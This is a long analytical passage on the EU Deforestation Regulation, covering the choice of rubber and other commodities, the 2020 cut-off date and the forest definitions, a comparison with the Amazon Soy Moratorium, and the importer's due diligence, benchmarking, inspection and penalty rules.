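Six measures remained, and the Commission combined them into five options. Four relied on mandatory due diligence, alone or with country benchmarking, public certification or compulsory labels. The fifth copied the EU's rules on illegal fishing, under which exporting countries must certify their catch and risk a ban if they fail to control such fishing. The Commission chose due diligence with benchmarking. It expected this to be the most effective of the due diligence options, partly because countries would have an incentive to earn a low-risk rating.

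The Commission based its estimate of the benefit on the Timber Regulation, which had kept out between 12 and 29 percent of illegal timber. It assumed that an improved system would do at least as well as the top of that range. It projected that, without a law, EU consumption would cause 248,000 hectares of deforestation a year by 2030. A 29 percent reduction would save 71,920 of those hectares, while a 12 percent reduction would save only 29,760. The Commission's estimate of companies' costs, between €158 million and €2.35 billion a year, is too wide to be very informative.

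### How rubber returned and what else changed

The Commission first considered eight commodities, then dropped maize and rubber on cost grounds. For each crop except wood, it divided the value of annual EU imports by the hectares of deforestation linked to them. This came to about €70,000 per hectare for palm oil, €580,000 for coffee, €880,000 for maize and €2.5 million for rubber. By this measure, covering rubber would burden a lot of trade for little reduction in deforestation.

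The calculation for rubber compared the trade value of a broad group of goods with the deforestation caused by a narrower one. The trade figure, about €17 billion, came from a customs category covering all rubber goods, including tyres and synthetic rubber. According to an analysis by the campaign group Mighty Earth, reported in Rubber Journal Asia's *Rubber dropped from EU anti-deforestation law; Mighty Earth appeals*, the deforestation figure of 6,830 hectares counted only imports of unprocessed natural rubber. The calculation therefore included the value of imported tyres, which made the law look more costly, but left out the forest cleared for the rubber in them.

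A draft of the assessment leaked before the proposal came out, which gave critics time to respond. Mighty Earth's *Why Rubber Must be Kept in the EU’s Anti-Deforestation Law* (2021) called for rubber to be put back, and *Flawed numbers underpin recommendations to exclude commodities from EU deforestation legislation* (2021), from the research network Focali, found "severe flaws" in the analysis. The Commission still left rubber out of its proposal. Parliament restored it in its negotiating position of September 2022, and it stayed in after talks with the Council.

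*Lobbying across policy stages*, which uses the deforestation proposal as a case study, argues that public pressure helps put a subject on the Commission's agenda, while expertise matters more once officials are designing the rules. Rubber fits this argument fairly well. More than a million campaign forms had not kept it in the proposal. Those who wanted it included then disputed the calculations, and they also needed a second institution to hear their case.

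Parliament won only some of its other demands.

| Demand from Parliament and campaigners | Commission proposal, 2021 | Law as adopted, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Rubber | Left out | Included |
| Maize | Left out | Left out, for later review |
| Savannahs, wetlands and other ecosystems | Left out | Left out, for later review |
| Duties for banks and investors | Left out | Left out, for later review |
| International human rights standards | Left out | Included where the producing country's laws apply them |
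| Public list of offenders | Left out | The Commission publishes final judgments against companies |
| Right of victims to sue under the law | Left out | Left out |

The regulation still left out maize, although Focali had found no stronger reason to exclude it than to exclude rubber. The negotiators also added charcoal, printed paper and some palm oil derivatives to the list of products.

The Council secured a more concrete definition of forest degradation. The Commission had proposed basing the definition on whether harvesting was sustainable, which inspectors would have struggled to prove. The Council wanted to base it on whether one type of forest had replaced another, and the final law does this.

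### Whether the pledges prepared the ground

The voluntary pledges may have delayed the law rather than led to it, by giving governments a reason to wait. The EU might also have arrived at much the same law without them, through the Timber Regulation and the Green Deal.

The Timber Regulation, which already required due diligence from importers, had the clearest influence on the Deforestation Regulation. Berning and Sotirov show that the Commission designed much of the new law to fix specific faults in the old one.

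| Problem under the Timber Regulation | Response in the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|
| Importers and inspectors had to judge foreign permits and laws | An EU definition of deforestation-free, which satellite images can help to check |
| Courts struggled with the vague term "negligible risk" | A legal definition of the term |
| Some member states carried out few checks | Minimum inspection levels |
| Companies used front firms to exploit an exemption for traders | Large traders have the same duties as importers |
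| Companies could hand their due diligence to outside organisations | Companies must carry it out themselves |

Sotirov and Cashore, in *Brussels Effect or Political Contestations*, likewise describe the law as an expansion of the earlier timber rules.

The Green Deal explains less of the EU's choice. It cannot have started the work, because the 2018 roadmap and the July 2019 policy paper came before it, but it may well have turned a vague promise into a bill. Campaigners thought the politics had shifted, and Global Witness' *A new ambitious blueprint for ending the EU’s complicity in global deforestation* says the new Commission and newly elected Parliament created a fresh opportunity.

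The law's central rule, which bars goods from land cleared after a fixed date even if the clearing was legal, came from the pledges and certification schemes. The Timber Regulation had required only that wood be legal where it was cut, and it had no cut-off date. By 2021 private schemes and trade associations were using cut-off dates from 1994 to 2020, and several of them lobbied the Commission to adopt their own dates. The pledges had also made the basic rule familiar to the companies that would have to follow it. The law's definition of forest, however, came from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

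Pledges had also prepared some industries in practical ways. In a survey the Commission cited, palm oil importers said they could trace 99 percent of their products to a mill. Cocoa in Côte d'Ivoire had no comparable system, but the law covers cocoa too. The Commission chose commodities by comparing deforestation with trade value and did not factor in each industry's progress on its pledges.

The voluntary pledges help explain why some companies supported the law. In a second article, *The coalitional politics of the European Union Regulation on deforestation-free products*, Berning and Sotirov identify two coalitions in favour of it, one focused on sustainable development and the other on the environment. Together they included EU institutions, member states, campaign groups and certifiers. A business coalition of multinationals, import-dependent companies and some EU farmers joined them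 for strategic reasons, and the three coalitions outweighed the opposition.

The article draws on the "Baptists and bootleggers" theory, named after American bans on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they brought in customers. The careful importer in the example above could support the law for either reason. The published consultation results do not separate companies with pledges from those without. If those with pledges supported the law markedly more often, even among firms of similar size in the same trade, that would be good evidence that the pledges had changed their interests.

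Private certification schemes gained no power under the law. Some scholars had expected public and private rules to strengthen each other, with certifiers providing standards and the state providing enforcement. Berning and Sotirov report that this had largely not happened for timber, and the new law reduces the role of certification further. A company may use a certificate as supporting information, but it remains responsible if the goods break the rules.

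Berning and Sotirov conclude that EU policymakers learned from the perceived failures of private schemes and the timber rules, at a politically favourable moment. They trace policy from the early 1990s to the 2021 proposal, using 104 documents, including official papers and statements from interest groups. These documents record the reasons people gave in public. Officials who wanted a law for other reasons would also have cited the failure of voluntary schemes, so the documents probably make learning look more important to the decision than it was.

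The dates give some support to the claim that pledges postponed the law. The Commission published a policy paper on deforestation in 2008 and had a study proposing specific legislative measures by 2013, but it didn't publish a roadmap until 2018. The largest pledges had 2020 deadlines, which gave governments an easy reason to wait. But the Timber Regulation only began to apply in 2013, and officials may have wanted to see how it worked before copying it. Many of the private schemes also began in the 1990s, after governments had failed to agree on a forest treaty and when the realistic alternative to voluntary action was often no action.

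Many companies supported the law, which suggests that they had not made their pledges mainly to prevent one. But they may have opposed a law until one looked likely. Several of the trade associations that the Commission quotes in favour of mandatory due diligence published their position in 2021, well after the Commission had begun work on legislation. Internal records from 2013 to 2018 would be better evidence. If officials rejected legislation in those years and gave the pledges as their reason, the case that the pledges delayed a law would be strong.

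The United States provides a rough test of all three explanations. The large traders and brands made their pledges for their worldwide business, so the United States had pledging companies too, and it also had a law against illegal timber. A US senator had introduced a bill on farm goods from illegally cleared land, but it had not passed when the EU adopted its regulation in 2023. Pledges and a timber law together were therefore not enough to produce a deforestation law. The EU also had a Commission willing to propose one and a Parliament that wanted more than the Commission had offered.

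## What counts as deforestation-free: the cut-off date and the forest definition

The Deforestation Regulation requires that goods come from land that was not converted from forest to farmland after 31 December 2020, and that they were produced legally in their country of origin. The European Commission (2026) confirms in its guidance to companies that goods must meet both conditions. Goods grown on land cleared of forest in 2021 therefore fail even if the farmer had a permit, as do goods from century-old fields that the farmer has no right to use.

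### Why legality alone was not enough

Extending the Timber Regulation's legality test to farm goods would still have allowed many goods grown on deforested land, because governments permit much of the clearing. In the Deforestation Regulation's preamble, the European Union cites an estimate that about 30 percent of tropical deforestation for commercial agriculture between 2013 and 2019 was legal. The data come mostly from countries with weak governance, so the legal share worldwide may be higher.

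A test based only on legality would have tempted governments to loosen their forest laws and would have put countries with strict laws at a disadvantage. The European Commission's *Minimising the risk of deforestation and forest degradation associated with products* (2021) points out that exporters in a strict country could lose access to the EU market while exporters in a laxer one kept it, even if the laxer country was losing more forest.

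Britain chose a narrower test than the EU. Oeschger and Sarmiento explain in *Due Diligence Requirements to Tackle Deforestation* that its Environment Act 2021 requires only that commodities comply with local law. Soy grown where a landowner cleared Amazon forest with a permit in 2022 would meet the British requirement but fail the European one.

The EU kept legality as a second condition alongside the deforestation test. The relevant laws include those on land use, environmental protection, labour, tax, corruption and human rights, as well as the principle that indigenous peoples must give free, prior and informed consent. They count only where they concern the legal status of the area of production. The legality condition has no cut-off date, so illegal clearing from before 2021 can still disqualify a product.

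The legality requirement can apply to more than the plot where the crop grows. The European Commission gives the example of a farm that grows soy on one plot and has cleared forest on another since 2020. The soy from the first plot is acceptable if the clearing was legal and the farmer grows no soy on the cleared land. If the clearing was illegal, that soy is not acceptable, because the legal status of the whole property is in question.

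### Where the cut-off date came from

The Commission took the idea of a cut-off date from private schemes, but it had to choose among many dates.

| Scheme or institution | Cut-off date |
|---|---|
| Forest Stewardship Council (wood) | 1994, as first set |
| Amazon Soy Moratorium | July 2006, later moved to July 2008 |
| EU renewable energy rules (crops for biofuel) | 2008 |
| Rainforest Alliance (cocoa, coffee and other crops) | 2014 |
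| European Parliament's 2020 resolution | 2015 at the latest |
| Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil | 2018 |
| European Cocoa Association, in a letter to the Commission | 2018 |
| FEFAC, the European feed makers' association (soy) | 2020 at the latest |
| Deforestation Regulation | 31 December 2020 |

There was much more agreement that the date should not lie in the future. If the Commission had announced in November 2021 that it would bar goods from land cleared after 2024, landowners would have had three years to clear forest and keep their access to the EU market, and a good reason to hurry. The Commission called this a "deforestation rush". With a date in the past, goods from any forest land cleared after the announcement are barred.

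A cut-off on the day of the proposal, 17 November 2021, would have prevented a rush to clear land nearly as well as one in 2020, so avoiding a rush does not by itself explain the choice. The European Commission gave six reasons for 2020, and three of them were about cost. Nearly all the farm goods then in trade came from land already in production by 2020, so a late date would affect fewer smallholders, cost importers less and make shortages less likely.

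Another reason for the cut-off date was that it matched existing international targets. Governments had promised under the UN's Sustainable Development Goals to halt deforestation by 2020, and the New York Declaration on Forests had the same deadline for companies, so the EU could present the date as holding others to a promise they had already made. A further reason was that satellite monitoring was improving quickly. Monthly high-resolution images of tropical forests, paid for by Norway, had become available from 2020, whereas an inspector checking a field cleared in 2008 would have had much less evidence. The Commission's last reason was that an earlier date would not bring back forest that was already gone.

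These are reasonable arguments, but choosing the end of 2020 over Parliament's 2015 excused roughly 50 million hectares of clearing, since the world was losing about 10 million hectares of forest a year. Much of that land probably never produced anything for Europe. The choice also favored growers who had cleared forest between 2015 and 2020 over those who had held back to satisfy a stricter private scheme.

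Some growers have the opposite complaint, that the cut-off date of 31 December 2020 is too early. A farmer who cleared forest with a permit in March 2021 did so eight months before the law was proposed. In the preamble, the European Union says it had to balance growers' expectations against environmental protection. It also exempted most goods produced before the law entered into force on 29 June 2023, but covered goods produced on the farmer's land after that date are still barred from the EU market.

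The Commission also wanted one date for every commodity, including any that the EU adds later, so that companies would not have to handle similar products under different dates. Neither postponement of the law has changed the cut-off date. Once companies have to comply, they will not be able to sell newly harvested soy in the EU if it was grown on land deforested during the delay. The Soy Moratorium's signatories, by contrast, moved their date from 2006 to 2008, which excused two years of clearing.

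A public cut-off date can also weaken a stricter private one. In December 2024, the trader Cargill replaced the Moratorium's 2008 date with 2020 in its own reporting, according to Mongabay's *Cargill weakens Amazon no-deforestation vow, raising concerns about wider backslide*. Cargill therefore no longer counts soy from Amazon land cleared between those dates as linked to deforestation.

### What the law counts as forest

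The European Union defines forest as land of more than 0.5 hectares with trees taller than 5 metres and canopy cover above 10 percent. Canopy cover is the share of the ground covered by tree crowns, seen from above. Young trees count if they can reach these thresholds where they stand, so a logged area that is growing back is still forest. Land mainly in agricultural or urban use is not forest, however many trees it has.

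The ten percent canopy cover threshold is low enough to include open woodland where most of the ground is in full sun. The law gives this woodland the same protection from farming as dense rainforest.

Deforestation means the conversion of forest to agricultural use, "whether human-induced or not". The definition therefore depends on how people use the land as well as on tree cover, and this has some surprising results:

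- A farmer who thins a forest and plants cocoa under the remaining trees has deforested the land, because crops grown under tree cover count as agriculture.
- Replacing forest with oil palm or rubber is deforestation, but replanting an old oil palm plantation is not.
- A eucalyptus plantation grown for timber is forest, so turning it into a soy field is deforestation.
- If a fire destroys a forest and a farmer then plants the land, that is deforestation. If the forest grows back, it is not.
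- Clearing forest for a road or a town is not deforestation under the law, and a company can sell the wood if the felling was legal.

The EU took these thresholds from the FAO but treats rubber differently. The FAO counts rubber plantations as forest, so a company could have replaced rainforest with rubber trees without this counting as deforestation. The EU's definition of forest excludes plantations of every covered commodity except wood.

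The Commission considered two main alternatives. One was to use the canopy thresholds that countries in the UN climate convention choose for themselves, between 10 and 30 percent, but this would have meant different standards for goods from different places. The other was the High Carbon Stock Approach, which palm oil companies use to decide what land they may clear. It sorts vegetation into classes by environmental value. The Commission accepted that such systems could give a better picture of degradation, but rejected them because they were not available worldwide and often depended on ground surveys. Officials in Europe can look at satellite images of any farm that supplies the EU, but there are too many farms for them to survey each one on the ground.

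The Commission has since mapped the world's forests as they stood in 2020. The map combines several satellite datasets at a resolution of 10 metres, according to the Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026). At that resolution, the smallest area that can count as forest takes up about 50 pixels. Dense rainforest should be easy to recognise, but shaded coffee and thin woodland will be harder because satellite images show trees more clearly than how people use the land under them.

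### Forest degradation

Logging can damage a forest without turning it into farmland, so the law also bars wood if the harvest caused forest degradation after the cut-off date. The law defines degradation as converting one type of forest into certain other types, or into land with too few trees to count as forest.

Primary forest consists of native trees and shows no clear sign of human activity. Naturally regenerating forest has mostly seeded itself, though people may have logged it. In a planted forest, people planted or sowed most of the trees. A plantation forest is an intensively managed planted forest with trees of one or two species, all the same age, in regular rows. "Other wooded land" has a canopy cover of 5 to 10 percent, or a combined cover of shrubs, bushes and trees above 10 percent.

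| Original forest | Becomes naturally regenerating forest | Becomes planted forest | Becomes plantation forest | Becomes other wooded land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | Allowed | Degradation | Degradation | Degradation |
| Naturally regenerating | No change of type | Allowed | Degradation | Degradation |

The law is more lenient about trees planted to restore or protect a forest. A planted stand that will resemble a naturally regenerating forest when mature does not count as a plantation.

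Inspectors can apply this definition fairly easily, but it excludes much of what an ecologist would call degradation. A company can log a primary forest for the first time and sell the wood in the EU, provided the forest then grows back naturally. It can also heavily log a naturally regenerating forest. The European Commission says that different levels of harvesting are acceptable as long as they do not change the forest's type in one of the listed ways.

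The harvest must also have caused the change. If a storm, disease or fire degraded the forest, a company may still sell the damaged wood, but it needs evidence of what happened. Sometimes a company does not know at harvest whether the owner will replant the forest, let it regrow or convert it. The company must then resolve that risk before selling the wood.

National governments had a direct interest in this definition because it applies to forestry inside the EU. According to Carbon Brief, a parliamentary source told EurActiv that including degradation was a "very bitter pill" for the Council. The final wording softened the effect. Less than 5 percent of Europe's forest area is undisturbed or natural, so most European forest owners can replace naturally regenerating forest with planted forest, as long as they do not create a plantation.

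### Three pieces of land under the Moratorium and the law

The Amazon Soy Moratorium is the natural benchmark for the EU law, although it has now largely collapsed. The main traders left in January 2026, after soy-growing states passed laws withdrawing tax benefits from participating companies. *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon* (Sá Pessoa, 2026) reports that the court upheld those state laws in August but also found the pact constitutional. The table applies the moratorium's rules and the EU law's rules to soy grown on three pieces of land.

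| Where the soy grew | Soy Moratorium | Deforestation Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon land legally cleared in 2012 | Barred | Allowed |
| Amazon forest cleared in 2022 | Barred | Barred, even with a permit |
| Cerrado savannah legally cleared in 2022 | Outside the pact | Barred if it met the definition of forest; otherwise allowed |

**Amazon land legally cleared in 2012** is acceptable under the EU law because the clearing was legal and took place before the cut-off date. The Moratorium was stricter, barring soy from any Amazon land cleared after July 2008, even if the owner had permission to clear it. Brazilian growers resented the pact for going further than national law.

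According to a study in *Science* described in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* (Bouças, 2026), only 739,000 hectares had been legally cleared since July 2008 and were available for soy. That is about a tenth of the area under soy in the Amazon. Most clearing since then broke Brazil's Forest Code, so soy from most of the cleared land should fail the EU's legality test, even where the clearing happened long before 2020.

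Blocked farms show the same pattern. *End of the Soy Moratorium puts 13 million hectares in the Amazon* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Moratorium blocked about 2,000 properties in the 2022/23 season, and that the soy industry's own assessment found 97 percent of the clearing on them was unauthorised. If importers check legality as carefully as they check the date, the law could exclude most of the soy that the Moratorium excluded. But an importer that looked only at satellite images from after 2020 would accept soy from any land cleared between 2008 and 2020, legally or not.

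If a farmer cleared more than 25 hectares of Amazon forest in 2022 and planted soy there, the Moratorium blocked the whole property. The EU law has no such allowance for smaller clearings, and it bars soy from the cleared plot. But if the clearing was legal, the farmer may still sell soy from older fields to the EU. The importer would then have to make sure that the farmer had not mixed the two harvests.

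The farmer might also have used the land for cattle. The Moratorium covered only soy, so it had no effect on forest cleared for pasture. The EU law bars the cattle too, along with any cocoa, coffee, palm oil or rubber from the same land.

The Moratorium covered more buyers than the EU law does. A farmer blocked under the Moratorium could not sell to any trader that had signed it, wherever the soy was going. Large multinationals that had signed handled about 60 percent of Amazon soy by the estimate Rajão and colleagues use, and about 90 percent according to Heilmayr and colleagues. Under the EU law, the same farmer loses only the European market, which takes 19 percent of the soy, and can still sell to China, which takes 30 percent. Blocked farmers could get around the Moratorium by selling to cooperatives and smaller traders, but usually at a lower price. Losing only European buyers would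 probably cost them less.

The EU Deforestation Regulation covers some Cerrado savannah cleared in 2022, whereas the Soy Moratorium covered only the Amazon. Savannah counts as forest under the Regulation if it has enough tree cover to meet the definition, as the denser parts of the Cerrado do. But Trase calculated in 2022 that the definition leaves out 74 percent of the region, or 79 million hectares. Brazilian law also permits a lot of clearing there, so a good deal of soy from newly cleared savannah can lawfully enter the EU.

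The gap matters because the Cerrado accounts for 65 percent of the deforestation linked to the EU's soy imports and 37 percent of that linked to its beef imports, according to SEI's *EU urged to widen deforestation law*. Clearing may also shift onto land the law leaves out.

Extending the law to other wooded land would reduce the share of the Cerrado left uncovered from 74 to 18 percent. It would also affect some traders much more than others. According to Global Canopy, the area of clearing linked to Bunge that falls under the law would rise from 6,920 to 24,600 hectares. Parliament wanted this extension, but the original law instead gave the European Commission one year from entry into force to consider including other wooded land, and two years to consider other ecosystems such as grasslands and wetlands. In its 2026 guidance, the Commission still described the assessment as future work,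 and in May 2026 it decided against proposing any further amendments to the basic legal text.

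## How the due diligence duty works, from plot coordinates to penalties

Suppose a ship brings 30,000 tonnes of Brazilian soybeans to Rotterdam in early 2027. The beans grew on 400 plots and are worth €12 million, at €400 a tonne. The company importing them is the operator, so it has to carry out due diligence on every one of the 400 plots and file a statement before it can sell the beans in the EU. (The cargo is invented, but the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Implementation of the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026) uses a similar example, a bulk soy shipment from several hundred plots.)

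*Regulation (EU) 2025/2650 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which amended the law in December 2025, reduced the duties of many companies further down the supply chain but left the importer's almost unchanged.

### Collecting the coordinates

The importer needs the location of every plot. For a plot larger than four hectares, it must supply a polygon, a series of points that trace the boundary. A single point is enough for a smaller plot or a place where a farmer keeps cattle. Each point needs a latitude and longitude to six decimal places. The sixth decimal place of latitude corresponds to about 11 centimetres on the ground, which is finer than an ordinary phone can measure, so the last digit or two of a phone's reading mean little. A phone is still accurate enough for the purpose, and it can record a location without network coverage.

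Each polygon has to describe one plot, so the importer cannot draw a single outline around a whole district. A tight outline also helps, because any deforestation inside it disqualifies everything grown on the plot. If a farmer legally cleared one corner of a property for pasture in 2022, declaring the whole property would disqualify the soy from an old field at the other end.

The law puts no duties on the Brazilian farmers unless they sell directly in the EU. The importer has to get the coordinates from them, usually through traders or cooperatives, and it is liable if the coordinates are wrong. If a farmer refuses to share the coordinates, the importer must leave that farmer's beans out. The importer does not need the names of farmers it does not buy from directly, and it does not need a land title if Brazilian law allows the farmer to sell without one.

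Besides the coordinates, the importer records the quantity, the harvest dates, its suppliers and customers, and evidence that the farmers grew the beans legally on land not deforested since the cut-off date. It has to keep these records for five years.

### What one bad plot does to a cargo

Suppose one of the 400 plots was forest until 2022 and produced 75 tonnes of the soy. If the importer discovers this while those beans are still in separate trucks, it can set them aside and lose €30,000 worth of cargo. Once they are mixed with the rest in a silo, nobody can separate them, and the importer may not sell any of the €12 million cargo in the EU. The European Commission confirms that a single deforested plot among several hundred bars the whole mixed cargo. The importer could still sell the beans in a country without such a law.

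At every step of the supply chain, the EU law bans mixing with goods of unknown origin or goods known to break the rules. This excludes mass balance, a kind of bookkeeping that many private schemes use. Under mass balance, a trader that buys 30 tonnes of certified beans and 70 tonnes of others can mix them all and sell any 30 tonnes as certified. This is cheap and still rewards the growers who met the standard. The law excludes it because the buyer may receive beans from newly cleared land, and the trader can go on buying from the people who cleared it.

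Beans from different farms may share a silo as long as all of them comply. The Finnish Food Authority's *Frequently asked questions about the EUDR* confusingly calls this "mass balance" too, but it sets the same condition.

Silos cause a further problem because few are ever completely empty. When an importer takes beans from a silo, it must declare every plot whose beans could be among them. If beans leave the silo in roughly the order they entered, the European Commission accepts a list of the plots that supplied the most recent deliveries, totalling twice the silo's capacity. For a 5,000-tonne silo, the list must cover the last 10,000 tonnes that went in, even if the importer takes out only 1,000. The importer is responsible for all those plots, including any that contributed nothing to its cargo. It cannot protect itself by declaring a whole region, since nobody could carry out due diligence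 on one.

A bulk importer therefore needs very low error rates. If each plot has the same small chance *p* of an undetected problem, and the problems are independent, then for *n* plots:

*chance that the cargo contains a bad plot = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With 400 plots and a 0.5 percent chance of missing a problem on each, the chance of missing at least one is 87 percent. To bring that below 5 percent, the importer would have to miss a problem on no more than about one plot in 7,800. The formula somewhat overstates the danger because real problems tend to cluster, for example among the suppliers of one careless cooperative. But importers still have good reason to divide their cargo into separate lots and to buy from a few large farms instead of many small ones. Buying from fewer, larger farms would be bad for smallholders. The law lets importers count training and investment for smallholders as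 a way of reducing risk, but does not require either.

### Assessing the risk and reducing it

After collecting the information, the importer must judge whether to believe it, using fourteen criteria set by the European Union. Some concern the place, such as how much forest it has, how fast people are clearing it, and whether indigenous peoples have made well-supported claims to the land. Others concern the state, including corruption, forged documents, weak law enforcement and armed conflict. The rest are mostly about the supply chain and the evidence, such as how hard it is to connect the beans to their plots and whether anyone along the chain has broken the rules before.

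For the soy cargo, the importer would probably start by overlaying the 400 polygons on a map of forest in 2020 and newer satellite images. Suppose 390 are clearly old fields, seven are too close to a forest edge to judge, and three overlap with recent clearing. The importer would exclude the three. For the seven, it might buy sharper images, ask for more documents or send an independent surveyor, all of which the law recognises as ways to reduce risk. It would also have to check whether production on all the remaining plots was legal, which satellite images cannot show. The European Commission says the evidence for this should be proportionate to the risk, with more detail only for riskier supply chains.

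The importer may sell the beans only if the remaining risk is nil or negligible. The law defines a negligible risk as one where, after a full assessment and any necessary measures, the goods "show no cause for concern". Because the law gives no percentage, two careful importers could reach different conclusions about the same plot, and courts will probably have to settle some of these cases.

Importers must review their risk assessments every year and be able to show inspectors how they reached their conclusions. Large importers must also appoint a compliance officer at management level, have an independent auditor check their procedures, and publish a yearly report on their due diligence.

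### Country benchmarking

How much of this work an importer must do depends on where the commodity grew. All countries started as standard risk when the law entered into force in June 2023, and the Commission can move a country, or part of one, to low or high risk. It must base its decision mainly on the rate of deforestation and forest degradation, how fast farmland for the covered commodities is expanding, and production trends for those commodities. It may also consider the country's forest laws and how well it enforces them, its agreements with the EU, its openness with data, its protection of human rights, and international sanctions on its trade in such goods. Before changing a country's rating, the Commission must notify that country's government and give it time to reply.

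The Commission published the first ratings on 22 May 2025, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1093* (2025).

| | Low risk | Standard risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries on the May 2025 list | 140, including all EU members, the United States and China | All others, including Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia and Côte d'Ivoire | Belarus, Myanmar, North Korea and Russia |
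| Importer must collect coordinates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Importer must assess and reduce risk in full | Only if there are warning signs | Yes | Yes |
| Minimum share of companies that inspectors check each year | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Minimum share of goods that they check each year | None | None | 9% of the quantity |

The four high-risk countries were all under UN or EU sanctions, and none is a major supplier of soy, beef, cocoa or palm oil to Europe. Brazil, which loses more forest than any other country, is in the standard class. The strictest inspection rate therefore applies to very little of the trade the law was written for, and the list mostly determines which countries get lighter treatment.

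The Commission's country ratings cover only the risk that goods come from deforested land, so a country with stable forests can be rated low-risk even if illegal land use is common there. An importer buying from such a country must still collect evidence that the goods were produced legally, but it can skip the full risk assessment unless there are signs of a problem.

The rating depends on where the commodity grew, so furniture made in China from Indonesian wood is rated standard-risk, like Indonesia. Before using the lighter procedure, an importer has to check how complicated the supply chain is and whether goods from riskier countries might have been mixed in. If an authority learns that goods from riskier countries may be passing through a low-risk country to evade the rules, it must act immediately.

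### Filing the statement and clearing customs

Before the soybeans clear customs, the importer files a due diligence statement in an online database that the Commission opened in December 2024. The statement gives the product, its customs code, the quantity, the country of production and the coordinates of the plots. The importer also declares that it has exercised due diligence and found no more than a negligible risk. By filing the statement, the importer takes legal responsibility for the goods. The Commission adopted the final rules for running the database on 13 July 2026, according to *EUDR nearing completion* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS.

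The database issues a reference number, which the importer gives to customs. If the database or an inspector identifies the cargo as high risk, the authorities must hold it for up to three working days, or 72 hours for perishable goods. They can extend the hold by three working days at a time while they investigate.

The Commission is building an automatic link between the database and national customs systems, so that customs officers can see at once whether inspectors want a cargo held. The 2025 amendment moved the deadline for the link from June 2028 to December 2029. Until it is running, customs officers and inspectors have to exchange this information by other means, and a cargo could clear customs before a warning arrives. Inspectors can still pursue the goods afterwards, because clearing customs does not prove that the goods comply.

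### Who owes what after the 2025 amendment

Suppose the importer sells its beans to a crushing company, which makes soybean oil and sells it to a supermarket. Under the original law, a large crusher and a large supermarket would each have had to confirm that the importer had exercised due diligence, and then file their own statements. Since the amendment, only the company that first places the goods on the market has to file, as the European Commission's *Delay until December 2026 and other developments* explains.

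| Company | Example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Soybean importer | Exercises due diligence, files a statement and passes on the reference number |
| Micro or small primary operator | Small forest owner in Finland who sells logs | Exercises due diligence and files one simplified declaration |
| First buyer after the operator | Crushing company | Keeps the reference number and the names of its suppliers and business customers for five years |
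| Later sellers | Supermarket selling soybean oil | Keep the names of their suppliers and any business customers for five years |

Large companies in the last two rows must also register in the database. The law calls a company that turns covered goods into other covered goods a "downstream operator" and one that only resells them a "trader", but both now have the same duties.

The crusher does not have to check that the reference number is genuine, or ask for one if none arrives, unless it knows that its supplier is an operator. It must tell the authorities if it learns that goods it has sold may break the rules. If a large company receives a well-supported complaint about goods it has not yet sold, it cannot sell them until it has verified that someone exercised due diligence on them.

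The change avoids much duplicate filing, but it also means only one company looks at the plots for most cargoes. The amendment acknowledges that large processors and retailers strongly influence supply chains, yet it requires little of them until someone complains.

Individuals and small businesses in low-risk countries can use the simplified declaration if they sell their own produce in the EU or export it from there. They file once instead of for every sale, estimate their yearly quantity, and may give a postal address instead of coordinates if it clearly identifies the land. Cattle farmers do not have to file if a national database holds the information and their government passes it on.

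The rule also applies to growers outside the EU, but few smallholders in the tropics sell directly to European customers. Most sell to a local dealer, in which case the importer is the operator and still needs the coordinates of the smallholders' plots. The rule is therefore likely to benefit mainly farmers and forest owners inside the EU.

Some users of soy have no duties under the regulation. Chicken is not a covered product, so a farmer who buys soybean meal from an EU crusher and sells the chickens that ate it has none. A farmer who imported the meal directly would be an operator. Beef is covered, so whoever first places it on the market has to make sure that any soy the cattle ate was deforestation-free, but does not have to collect coordinates for the feed.

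### Inspections

Each member state appoints authorities, who normally inspect without warning. They start with the paperwork, examining both the importer's general procedures and the evidence for particular goods. If something looks wrong, they can inspect the goods, study satellite images, or order chemical or DNA tests to find out where a product came from. They can also visit the farm, but only if the producing country agrees.

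The minimum inspection rates in the table above apply separately to each commodity in each member state. A country with 1,000 companies selling standard-risk soy products would have to check at least 30 of them a year. Inspectors must choose companies according to risk, so one with a bad record or a complicated supply chain should be checked much more often than the roughly once in 33 years it could expect under random selection. Inspectors must also investigate when they receive credible information about a breach, even if they have met their quota.

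The amendment made the quotas less demanding. Under the original law, large traders counted as operators, so checking one meant examining its due diligence. The amendment puts importers, large processors and large retailers into one total, and an inspection of a processor or retailer now counts once officials check its list of suppliers and customers. The text appears to let an authority meet much of its quota this way, which would be quicker than checking importers but would reveal little about where the goods grew.

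By 30 April each year, governments must publish the number and results of their inspections and any penalties they imposed. That should make it fairly easy to see whether a country is doing the minimum.

### Penalties

If inspectors find a breach, they must first order the company to correct it. Depending on the breach, it may have to fix its paperwork, keep the goods off the market, recall them, or donate or dispose of them. Inspectors can also seize goods while they investigate.

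Member states set the penalties, but the law specifies what these must include:

- fines that reflect the environmental damage and the value of the goods, and that rise for repeat offenders
- confiscation of the goods and of the revenue from selling them
- exclusion from public contracts and public funding for up to 12 months
- for serious or repeated breaches, a temporary ban on selling covered goods and a ban on using the lighter procedure for low-risk countries

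For a company, the *maximum* fine in national law must be at least 4 percent of its annual turnover in the EU. A government can set its maximum higher, and the maximum must rise where necessary to exceed what the company gained from the breach. A court can impose much less for a small breach, although the 4 percent figure is often misread as a minimum fine.

The earlier example of two soy importers gives an idea of whether these penalties would deter cheating. The careless importer sold 10,000 tonnes a year at €420 a tonne, for a turnover of €4.2 million, and could save €120,000 a year by faking its paperwork. A fine of 4 percent of its turnover would be €168,000. If inspectors check 3 percent of companies and always catch the cheats among them, the expected fine is about €5,000 a year, far less than the saving. If they also confiscate the whole year's revenue, the expected loss rises by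 €126,000 to about €131,000, slightly more than the importer saves by cheating.

This calculation may overstate how strongly the fine deters violations, because an inspector who finds one bad cargo may not be able to prove that the rest were bad too. But it also leaves out the sales ban and the damage to the company's reputation, either of which could cost more than the fine. The law's deterrent effect will depend largely on how often inspectors check risky companies and whether courts use confiscation.

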